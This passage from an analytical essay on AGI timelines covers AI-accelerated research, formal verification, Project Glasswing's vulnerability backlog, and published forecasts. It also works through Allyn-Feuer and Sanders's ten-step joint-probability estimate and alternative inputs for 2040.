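3. Researchers find the easy improvements first. Keeping up the faster pace after several months therefore takes more, perhaps a tenfold gain.

Cotra stresses that the tenfold figure is very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain. The speed-up formula gives the same overall doubling if AI makes 56% of the work ten times faster.

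### Research tasks that need judgement

Even within research, AI helps more with some tasks than with others. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. In November, it reported that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

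In November, METR tested models on work that no program can grade. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is hard to train models for such work because success is vague or takes months to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI will spread slowly, was not surprised by the results but said that understanding them properly would take much more work.

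The evaluation result matters for deployment because designing tests is one of the steps that AI is supposed to shorten. AI can already write test cases in bulk, but someone still has to work out which mistakes would ruin a client, so for now AI adds much more to the quantity of testing than to its design. That could change within a model generation or two, and researchers at Anthropic told METR they saw "signs of life" in AI's autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training.

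### Proofs that once took years

AI has saved more time in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software behaves as intended, than in any other part of making systems dependable. Experts once spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

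The seL4 proofs establish much stronger statements than Claude's do. They cover what the system does, and the absence of common programming errors follows as a side effect. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs show that certain test programs built from the libraries will not crash on inputs under 64 megabytes, within a model of one type of chip and the Linux operating system. This doesn't rule out wrong results, such as a payroll library miscalculating tax.

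Mathematics allows a fairer comparison, because the theorem is the same whoever proves it. In 2024 mathematicians began writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which they expected to take several years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, completed one in 11 days, and that the proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

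For a firm that wants an unsupervised accounting agent, the most useful proofs would be about the ordinary code around the agent. For example, AI could prove that the program enforcing a $20,000 payment limit never lets a larger payment through. That proof would strengthen one row of the safety case described earlier, but not the row about whether the agent understands the receipts.

### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

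Speeding up one step can simply move the queue to the next. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used its models to look for security flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the company's public records for September and November:

| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
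| Findings made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

After removing duplicates and withdrawn findings, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. At a rate of 15 fixes every eight weeks, clearing those reports would take about 49 years.

The true record must be better than that. Anthropic updates the list only occasionally, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to the company's work. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without the fixes appearing on Anthropic's list. The total of 37,966 candidates is also a poor basis for a success rate, because it includes every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude reports, before anyone has assessed it (Anthropic, 2026).

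Even so, both sides agree that human review is causing the delay. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by early October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and that Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The company now lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, went through 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones.

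AI can also write the repairs, but a careful maintainer will read each one before accepting it. Skipping that check would mean already trusting AI to work unsupervised. Until people reach level 2 in a given kind of work, their reading speed limits how much AI can help them get there sooner.

### Whether faster research feeds on itself

If today's models double the pace of research, better ones might triple it, and those would produce better ones still. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress within months. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation from the Anthropic assessment implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a similar view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI). He points out that the researcher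 Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The outcome depends on how fast research gets harder and how much of it consists of experiments. Suppose each doubling of the efficiency of AI's algorithms also doubles the research labour that AI can supply, but takes 1.5 times as much research as the doubling before. If research needs only labour and the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 4.5 months and the third 3.4. If this pattern continued forever, all the doublings together would take two years, although some physical limit would stop them first.

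If experiments matter as much as labour, as in Cotra's calculation, and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the labour yields only 1.4 times as much research. The second doubling then takes 6.4 months and the tenth about ten months, so progress slows unless companies install more chips for experiments.

Experiments may be a tighter limit than this. In the square-root model, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up algorithmic progress tenfold. If half of the work were experiments that thought could not replace, the speed-up formula would never allow more than a doubling. Better researchers waste fewer experiments, so the real speed-up is probably between these two figures, but nobody outside the laboratories has good data on it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next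 year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

Sceptics doubt that the recent jump will last or that it means much outside benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Claude Mythos Preview, which produced much of the spring jump, may have been so good because it was unusually large. If so, progress would slow again once computing power returned to its trend. METR had access to private figures on training computation and rejected faster growth in it as the cause, so its view deserves more weight. Naam's objection about benchmarks is harder to answer. He found that, for the same models, the 80% time horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

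A runaway improvement in the next few years is therefore possible but far from established. Worldwide use of reliable AGI by 2040 would require a much smaller speed-up. The MIT figures, which come from models released before the acceleration began, suggest that between 2036 and 2039 AI will reach 99% reliability on office work that a person has to judge. If AI also improved twice as fast at that kind of work from now on, the range would move to roughly 2031 to 2033. If a tenth of firms in leading countries relied on unsupervised agents by the start of 2033, about 72% would do so by the start of 2040, compared with 30% if adoption reached a tenth in 2037. However, METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and its own tests of judgement are a good reason to expect a smaller gain on this office work. The dates for software would move less, because the recent time-horizon trends already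 include much of the acceleration.

### Concrete, follow-up and signatures

AI could help finish the engineering studies and permits for construction projects sooner. These account for part of the five years that a typical American power plant waited between requesting a grid connection and opening. xAI's 122-day build in Memphis shows how fast a company can move when it avoids most of the queue. But AI can't move a new turbine order ahead of those already in line, and TSMC's first advanced plant in Arizona took nearly four years even with some of the best engineers in the industry. Robots could eventually do the building too, but companies would first have to make enough reliable ones.

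Waiting for outcomes leaves the least room. The Swedish mammography trial took 57 months from the first woman enrolled to the published result:

| Stage of the trial | Time taken | With the last stage ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling about 106,000 women | 20 months | 20 months |
| Following the last of them for two years | 24 months | 24 months |
| Collecting records, analysing and publishing | 13 months | 1.3 months |
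| Total | 57 months | 45 months |

Only 23% of the time went on work that AI could have done, so even perfect AI would have saved barely a year. More hospitals could have enrolled the women sooner, but only a decision to accept earlier evidence can shorten a two-year follow-up. The trial had shown in 2023 that AI cut the radiologists' workload. A regulator could rely on that result and the number of cancers found at screening, and accept the risk that later cases would change the conclusion.

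That choice belongs to the last group of steps, the ones that need somebody's agreement. Agreement can come quickly when the evidence is easy to check. Independent mathematicians confirmed Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release, because computers could check every line. An insurer pricing an accounting agent has no such proof to check, so it wants to see a few years of claims. Regulators could use AI to read applications faster, but they would first have to make sure that it doesn't miss the same errors as the AI they are approving. Some waits are also deliberate. Public consultations, and the 60-to-90-day pause that Amodei proposes between models, are meant to give people time.

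### When models improve faster than people can test them

Some people argue that rapid progress could delay wide use rather than hasten it, because tests, laws and public trust can't keep up. There is evidence that tests are falling behind. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that its most concrete tests of AI's research ability had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer registered improvements. Kinniment and colleagues named the same difficulty in the title of METR's November update.

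But a buyer can fall behind the newest model and still deploy an agent on schedule. Suppose an agent needs a year of testing and a better one appears every six months. A hospital that keeps to its first choice will have a tested agent after a year. Two newer models will be out by then, but the agent will be as good as it was when the hospital chose it. If the hospital restarted testing with every release, it would never finish. Rapid progress therefore delays deployment only if the developer withdraws the old model, or if the buyer keeps switching to a newer one or waiting for the next.

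If errors halved every year, a cautious firm would have good reason to delay an expensive installation, just as people put off buying computers in the 1990s. Once an agent is good enough for the job, the firm has less reason to wait, because each month of delay costs it more in wages than a slightly better agent would save. The limited number of skilled reviewers is a harder problem, because they would have to divide their time among more models. A government could reduce their workload by requiring full tests only for the versions that firms intend to keep for several years.

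Slow lawmaking need not delay AI in work that requires no approval, such as ordinary bookkeeping in most places. But lawmakers can also react suddenly. If agents spread before anyone understands how they fail, a serious accident becomes more likely, and one bad enough could lead to the long pause that some senators and researchers already want. Doubling the speed of research would bring reliable AI for judged office work forward by five or six years, and a five-year pause would cancel nearly all of that gain.

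## Published forecasts and how a joint probability is calculated

Published forecasts of AGI range from 2027 to 2116, mainly because forecasters define the term differently. Some predict when AI could replace a laboratory's own researchers, and others when machines could do every job. Few consider whether anyone would be using the system. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) comes closest to the 2040 question. It multiplies the probabilities of ten steps to get 0.4%. Its estimate of running costs now looks far too high, and any calculation of this kind depends heavily on its inputs. For 2040, defensible inputs give 2% to 39% for unsupervised office work (level 2) and about 0.01% to 6% for level 3.

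### Forecasts of when AI could do the work

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, whose model of AI progress Gould and Bostock used to estimate the effect of waiting periods. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The term means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

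Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculate that AI's help alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that much by November. They then extrapolated several trends to the arrival of the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
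|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, continuing its recent trend | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods use recent data from the same company, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasts also leave out politics. AI Futures Project decided in August that its dates would assume development as fast as technically feasible. Its members also adjust the model's output using their own judgement. The model gave a 70% chance that AI could replace a company's software engineers by January 2030, and Brendan Halstead lowered this to 60%, partly to allow for unknown problems.

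The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have changed considerably. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the replacement of software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. It is sensible to change a forecast when new evidence arrives, but someone planning for 2040 should expect these dates to move again.

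One of the group's methods measures use indirectly. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates the revenue of frontier AI companies, which was then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That sum is close to the world's current annual output. Growth will almost certainly slow before then, so the date is a poor guide to when AI will do most of the world's work.

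### The expert panel's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much to run as human labour and still qualify.

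The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

These two dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. The experts put a quarter of the remaining 80% before the end of 2039 and three quarters before the end of 2065. Their overall chance by the end of 2039 is therefore about 20%. It reaches 50%, which is five eighths of 80%, around 2057 or 2058. Both figures are approximate because medians from a group don't combine exactly.

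The definition demands much more than the competence of a skilled employee. An AI that kept accounts as well as most accountants would still not meet it, because it has to outperform nine in ten of them, and nine in ten people in every other office profession. The experts expect AI to matter a great deal even if it doesn't meet the definition. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as agriculture, and a 70% chance that it would be at least as important as electricity.

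The panel's short-term forecasts already look too slow. The median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, and its 80% horizon is a quarter as long, the same ratio as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its 80% horizon is already ten hours. The panel might well give earlier AGI dates if the institute asked again now.

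Forecasters on the website Metaculus answer a different question: "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" A single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person, and do well on exams in many subjects. It also has to write working programs and assemble a detailed model car from instructions. The median answer in December 2024 was 2031. Assembling the car takes physical skill, which the institute's definition leaves out. But "tested" means only that the system has passed those four tests, and nobody has to sell or use it.

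### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

The 2023 survey mentioned at the start, run by the research group AI Impacts, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do so for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but the medians were 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks.

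Respondents were told in both questions to think about feasibility, not adoption, so the 69 years between the two forecasts are not a reliable measure of how long deployment takes, although Sarma and colleagues partly treat them as one. Some respondents may have included adoption anyway, but the survey doesn't show how many.

Perhaps people who hear "task" imagine something like an exam question, while people who hear "surgeon" imagine a whole working day, with frightened patients and things going wrong. The survey encouraged this by asking the second group about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, before asking about all jobs. If this is the reason for the gap, it comes from the parts of a job that a list of tasks leaves out. Deployed systems also have to deal with those parts, so the survey is a good reason to distrust any forecast for jobs that is based only on tasks,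 though it doesn't show how many years to add.

The survey is now three years old, and its forecasts were changing quickly. The same questions had produced medians of 2060 and 2164 a year before the survey.

### Who has been right so far

In the last two years, most forecasters have underestimated what AI would be able to do. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

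In January, Cotra guessed that the time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. That soon looked too low, and in March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The new guess may turn out too high if the reported working week is right.

By contrast, forecasts of when people will use a technology have often been too optimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, the earliest from 1940. By 2023, 27 of them had proved too optimistic, and it was too early to judge the other four. The list is not a random sample, since it was included to support an argument and eight of the predictions came from Tesla's chief executive. But it does cover the time between an impressive demonstration and a service that people depend on, which is part of the 2040 question but not of Todd's comparison.

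### Ten steps to 0.4%

Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. They wrote their essay for a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already working at scale for at most $25 an hour, including the cost of any robot body, so an AI as clever as a person but too expensive to replace one would not count. Their definition is close to level 3.

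They used the standard rule for the probability that several things all happen:

P(all) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × …

Each number is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of a step if all the earlier ones have succeeded.

| Step by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for it to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
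| Running it costs less than $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent good, cheap robots and make them in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

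Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the last five steps together a 38% chance of success. Some of their estimates use simple historical rates. For example, a severe depression happens about once in 200 years, so there is roughly a 10% chance of one in twenty years. Half of those depressions would delay AGI past 2043, which gives a 5% risk. They argue that AGI would itself make war more likely, because a country that expected to lose its markets and its military strength might attack first.

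They admit that multiplying ten probabilities will almost certainly give a small number. They invite readers to substitute their own estimates and predict that few will get above 10%. If all ten steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of 79% for the joint probability to reach 10%, and 93% for it to reach 50%.

### Where the 16% for running cost came from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from an estimate that the human brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. An AI that needed as much computation would occupy 50,000 to 500,000 H100 chips running at full speed. They give an 80% chance that AGI will need between 1/10,000 and 10,000 times the brain's computation.

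They also estimate that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and that hardware would improve at most about 100-fold in 15 years. Software would therefore have to supply the remaining factor of 1,000.

A simplified calculation gives almost the same answer as theirs. Let x be the number of powers of ten by which AGI's needs differ from the brain's, and suppose x follows a bell curve centred on zero, with 80% of the probability between −4 and 4. The standard deviation is then about 3.1, and software is good enough if x is −3 or less:

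P(x ≤ −3) = Φ(−3 / 3.1) ≈ 17%

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combined full distributions for software and hardware and got 16%.

This result depends largely on the estimate of how many operations a second the brain performs. Other estimates are around 10¹⁵. Lowering the centre of the curve to that figure, with everything else unchanged, would raise this probability from 17% to 79% and the final joint probability from 0.4% to about 2%.

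Current models appear to need far less computation than either figure suggests. In the earlier middle estimate for the world's chips, one AI worker needs about 4 × 10¹³ useful operations a second, roughly ten million times fewer than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate for the brain. This is why an hour of software work can already cost $1 to $10.

Those prices apply only to work that AI can already do, and the rest may be harder. If the missing abilities took a thousand times as much computation, an hour that now costs $5 would cost $5,000. But if prices kept falling thirteenfold a year, that hour would cost about $30 two years later. Even if prices fell much more slowly, 16% would be far too low for office work.

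### How the other steps have held up

In the three and a half years since the essay, events have affected the ten steps very differently.

| Step | 2023 estimate | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | Models prove famous conjectures but still do badly at much office work that needs judgement |
| Fast learning | 40% | Training many copies at once works very well where a program can mark the answers, and less well elsewhere |
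| Running cost | 16% | Already under $25 an hour for many tasks |
| Robots | 60% | Companies ship thousands of humanoids a year, but few can get through a shift without help |
| Chips and power | 46% | Computing power more than doubles each year, though new data centres wait years for grid connections |
| Regulation | 70% | No country has stopped development, but American politicians have proposed bans |
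| Delay caused by AI | 90% | No known delay at an AI's suggestion, though Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks to work on safety |
| War | 70% | Taiwan's chip factories are still running |
| Pandemics and depressions | 90% and 95% | Neither has interrupted the growth in AI spending |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders illustrated the first step with tasks that AI had failed to master. One was simulating a tiny worm with 302 nerve cells. After a decade, the project could not make the simulated worm crawl or eat. They said they didn't expect AGI to come from brain simulation, and AI has advanced a long way without it. Another task was driving. They wrote that Waymo had not reached human-level performance in 14 years and that it wasn't obvious that AI drivers would match people on cost and quality by 2043. Given Waymo's record since, they were too cautious about safety but have so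 far been right that the service would spread slowly.

Their chip estimate has held up better than their estimate of running cost. They thought supplying the chips would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. A wafer holds about 60 chips of the H100's size. At today's efficiency, with four agents on every task, replacing the hours of a billion office workers would take nearly 700 million H100s, or about 12 million wafers. That is near the middle of their range on a logarithmic scale. Faster chips and smaller models should considerably reduce the number of wafers needed by the 2030s.

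The risk of derailment should also be lower for 2040 because less time remains. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 60% chance that no war, pandemic or depression would derail AGI development over twenty years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of avoiding derailment over the fourteen years to 2040 would be 70%.

If a reader raises the probabilities of the first two steps to 85% and 80%, raises those for running cost and chips to 90% each, and leaves the other six unchanged, the joint probability increases from 0.4% to 12%. This is slightly above the level that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought would be hard to reach.

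### Objections to the ten steps, and the replies

Some critics thought the list included steps AGI doesn't need. One asked why AI would have to learn faster than people, since a human can learn most physical skills from scratch in ten years and the deadline was twenty years away. Developers can also run 10,000 copies of a system at once and combine what they learn. Sanders replied that whether the step is needed depends on when the algorithms arrive. If they arrive in 2038, only about four years remain for training. Copies also can't always practise in parallel, because simulations are imperfect and real experience is slow. Sanders could not see, for example, how thousands of AIs would learn to teach swimming by trial and error on real children, but conceded that this might be a failure of imagination.

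Sanders's reply is strong for work like teaching swimming but weak for accountancy, where an agent can practise on millions of old files. So the fast-learning step probably belongs in a calculation for level 3 but matters much less for level 2.

Another objection was that the list ignored other routes, such as AI becoming good at research first and then using that skill to work out cheaper chips, better robots and faster ways to learn. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that they had chosen steps that didn't depend on any particular technology, and Sanders agreed that research was one possible route. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI has begun to follow it. But this route changes the probabilities of the later steps without removing them, since someone still has to make the robots that AI designs.

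The most technical objection concerned trade-offs. Suppose a project succeeds if the sum of five random scores is above average, which gives it an even chance. Requiring each score to be above average would give a probability of 1/32, or 3%, because that method ignores the fact that one very good score can make up for several poor ones. Similarly, very efficient software can make up for expensive chips. The critic later accepted that the running-cost step allows for this, since it covers software and hardware together. But there are similar trade-offs between steps, because the less computation AGI needs, the fewer chip factories and power stations have to be built.

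Sanders replied that the critics were multiplying the wrong kind of probability, because the essay's figures are conditional. Its figure for chip production, for instance, assumes that AGI already exists and is cheap to run, and would otherwise have been much lower. Sanders also argued that the total was small because it reflected uncertainty about every step, and that it was the critics who were overconfident, because they thought several steps very likely.

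That argument works only if the uncertainties are independent. Someone who gives each of ten steps a 50% chance because nobody knows the real odds, and then multiplies, ends up 99.9% sure that the whole project will fail, despite being unsure about every step.

Critics have paid less attention to the list's omissions. It has no separate step for testing a system's reliability, deciding who pays when it fails, or the years firms take to reorganise. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require use at scale, so these steps belong in their calculation, and adding them would lower the joint probability.

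### Why it matters whether the steps depend on each other

If ten steps each have an 80% chance of success and are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 11%. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the chance is 80%.

Real steps are usually somewhere in between. Suppose there is an even chance that AGI turns out to be easy, in which case every step has a 95% chance, or hard, in which case every step has a 65% chance. Each step taken alone still has an 80% chance. The chance that all ten succeed is

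½ × 0.95¹⁰ + ½ × 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 31%

That is almost three times the answer for independent steps, because each success is evidence that AGI is easy. A forecaster who accounts for this would raise the 80% estimate to 90% for the fifth step after four successes, and to 94% for the tenth step after nine.

People find this hard. To estimate the tenth step, they have to imagine a world where nine surprising things have already happened, but most of what they know comes from a world where none has. They also get little feedback, because nobody can score a forecast about robots in a world with cheap AGI until cheap AGI exists. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

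Dependence between steps can also lower the joint probability. If success at the early steps makes war or a ban more likely, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue, the later probabilities should be lower than they would be in an ordinary decade. The proposed American bans are some evidence for this, since they followed rapid progress.

### Two sets of inputs for 2040

The next table applies the same method to the end of 2040, with steps for reliability, approval and adoption. Level 2 here means that most firms in the leading countries leave most of their office work to agents whose results nobody checks. Requiring the same of poorer countries would lower both totals. The inputs only illustrate how much the totals can vary, so neither column is a forecast.

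| Step, given the ones above it | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do most skilled mental work | 95% | 80% |
| Agents reach 99% reliability on a day's judged work by 2035 | 80% | 35% |
| They cost less than the workers, checks included | 98% | 85% |
| There are enough chips and power | 97% | 85% |
| Testers, insurers and regulators accept unsupervised use | 85% | 50% |
| Most firms in leading countries adopt it in time | 75% | 35% |
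| No pause, war or slump delays this past 2040 | 85% | 60% |
| **Level 2** | **39%** | **2.1%** |
| Robots can work whole shifts without help by the early 2030s | 60% | 20% |
| Companies make enough machines for much of the world's physical work | 40% | 10% |
| Poorer countries use them widely too | 60% | 20% |
| **Level 3** | **5.6%** | **0.008%** |

The favourable column assumes that agents keep improving at office work about as fast as they have at freelance projects. The unfavourable column gives more weight to the slower progress in the MIT data. No input in either column is absurd, but the totals differ 18-fold for level 2 and more than 600-fold for level 3.

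Someone who finds the two columns equally believable can combine them in two ways. Averaging each row and then multiplying the averages gives 11% for level 2 and 0.45% for level 3. Averaging the two totals gives 21% and 2.8%. Averaging the totals is right if the favourable conditions tend to occur together, for example because one fast-improving technology causes most of them. The 0.45% is close to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure only by coincidence, but it shows that treating related steps separately can produce a number that small.

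Running cost, which had the lowest probability in the 2023 essay, now makes little difference. Changing that row alone from unfavourable to favourable raises the level 2 total from 2.1% to 2.4%. The same change raises the total to 4.9% for reliability and 4.6% for adoption. For level 3, the number of machines matters most, changing the total fourfold on its own.

The figure in the row for pauses, wars and slumps depends on how much time is left before the deadline once everything else is ready. A two-year delay would mean missing the deadline if everything else were ready only in late 2039, but not if it were ready by 2037. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's hope that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two", far more than the four months or so they expect from a 60-day wait. Even a two-year slowdown would probably leave level 2 achievable in the favourable column, but in the unfavourable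 column it would use up most of the time firms need for adoption.
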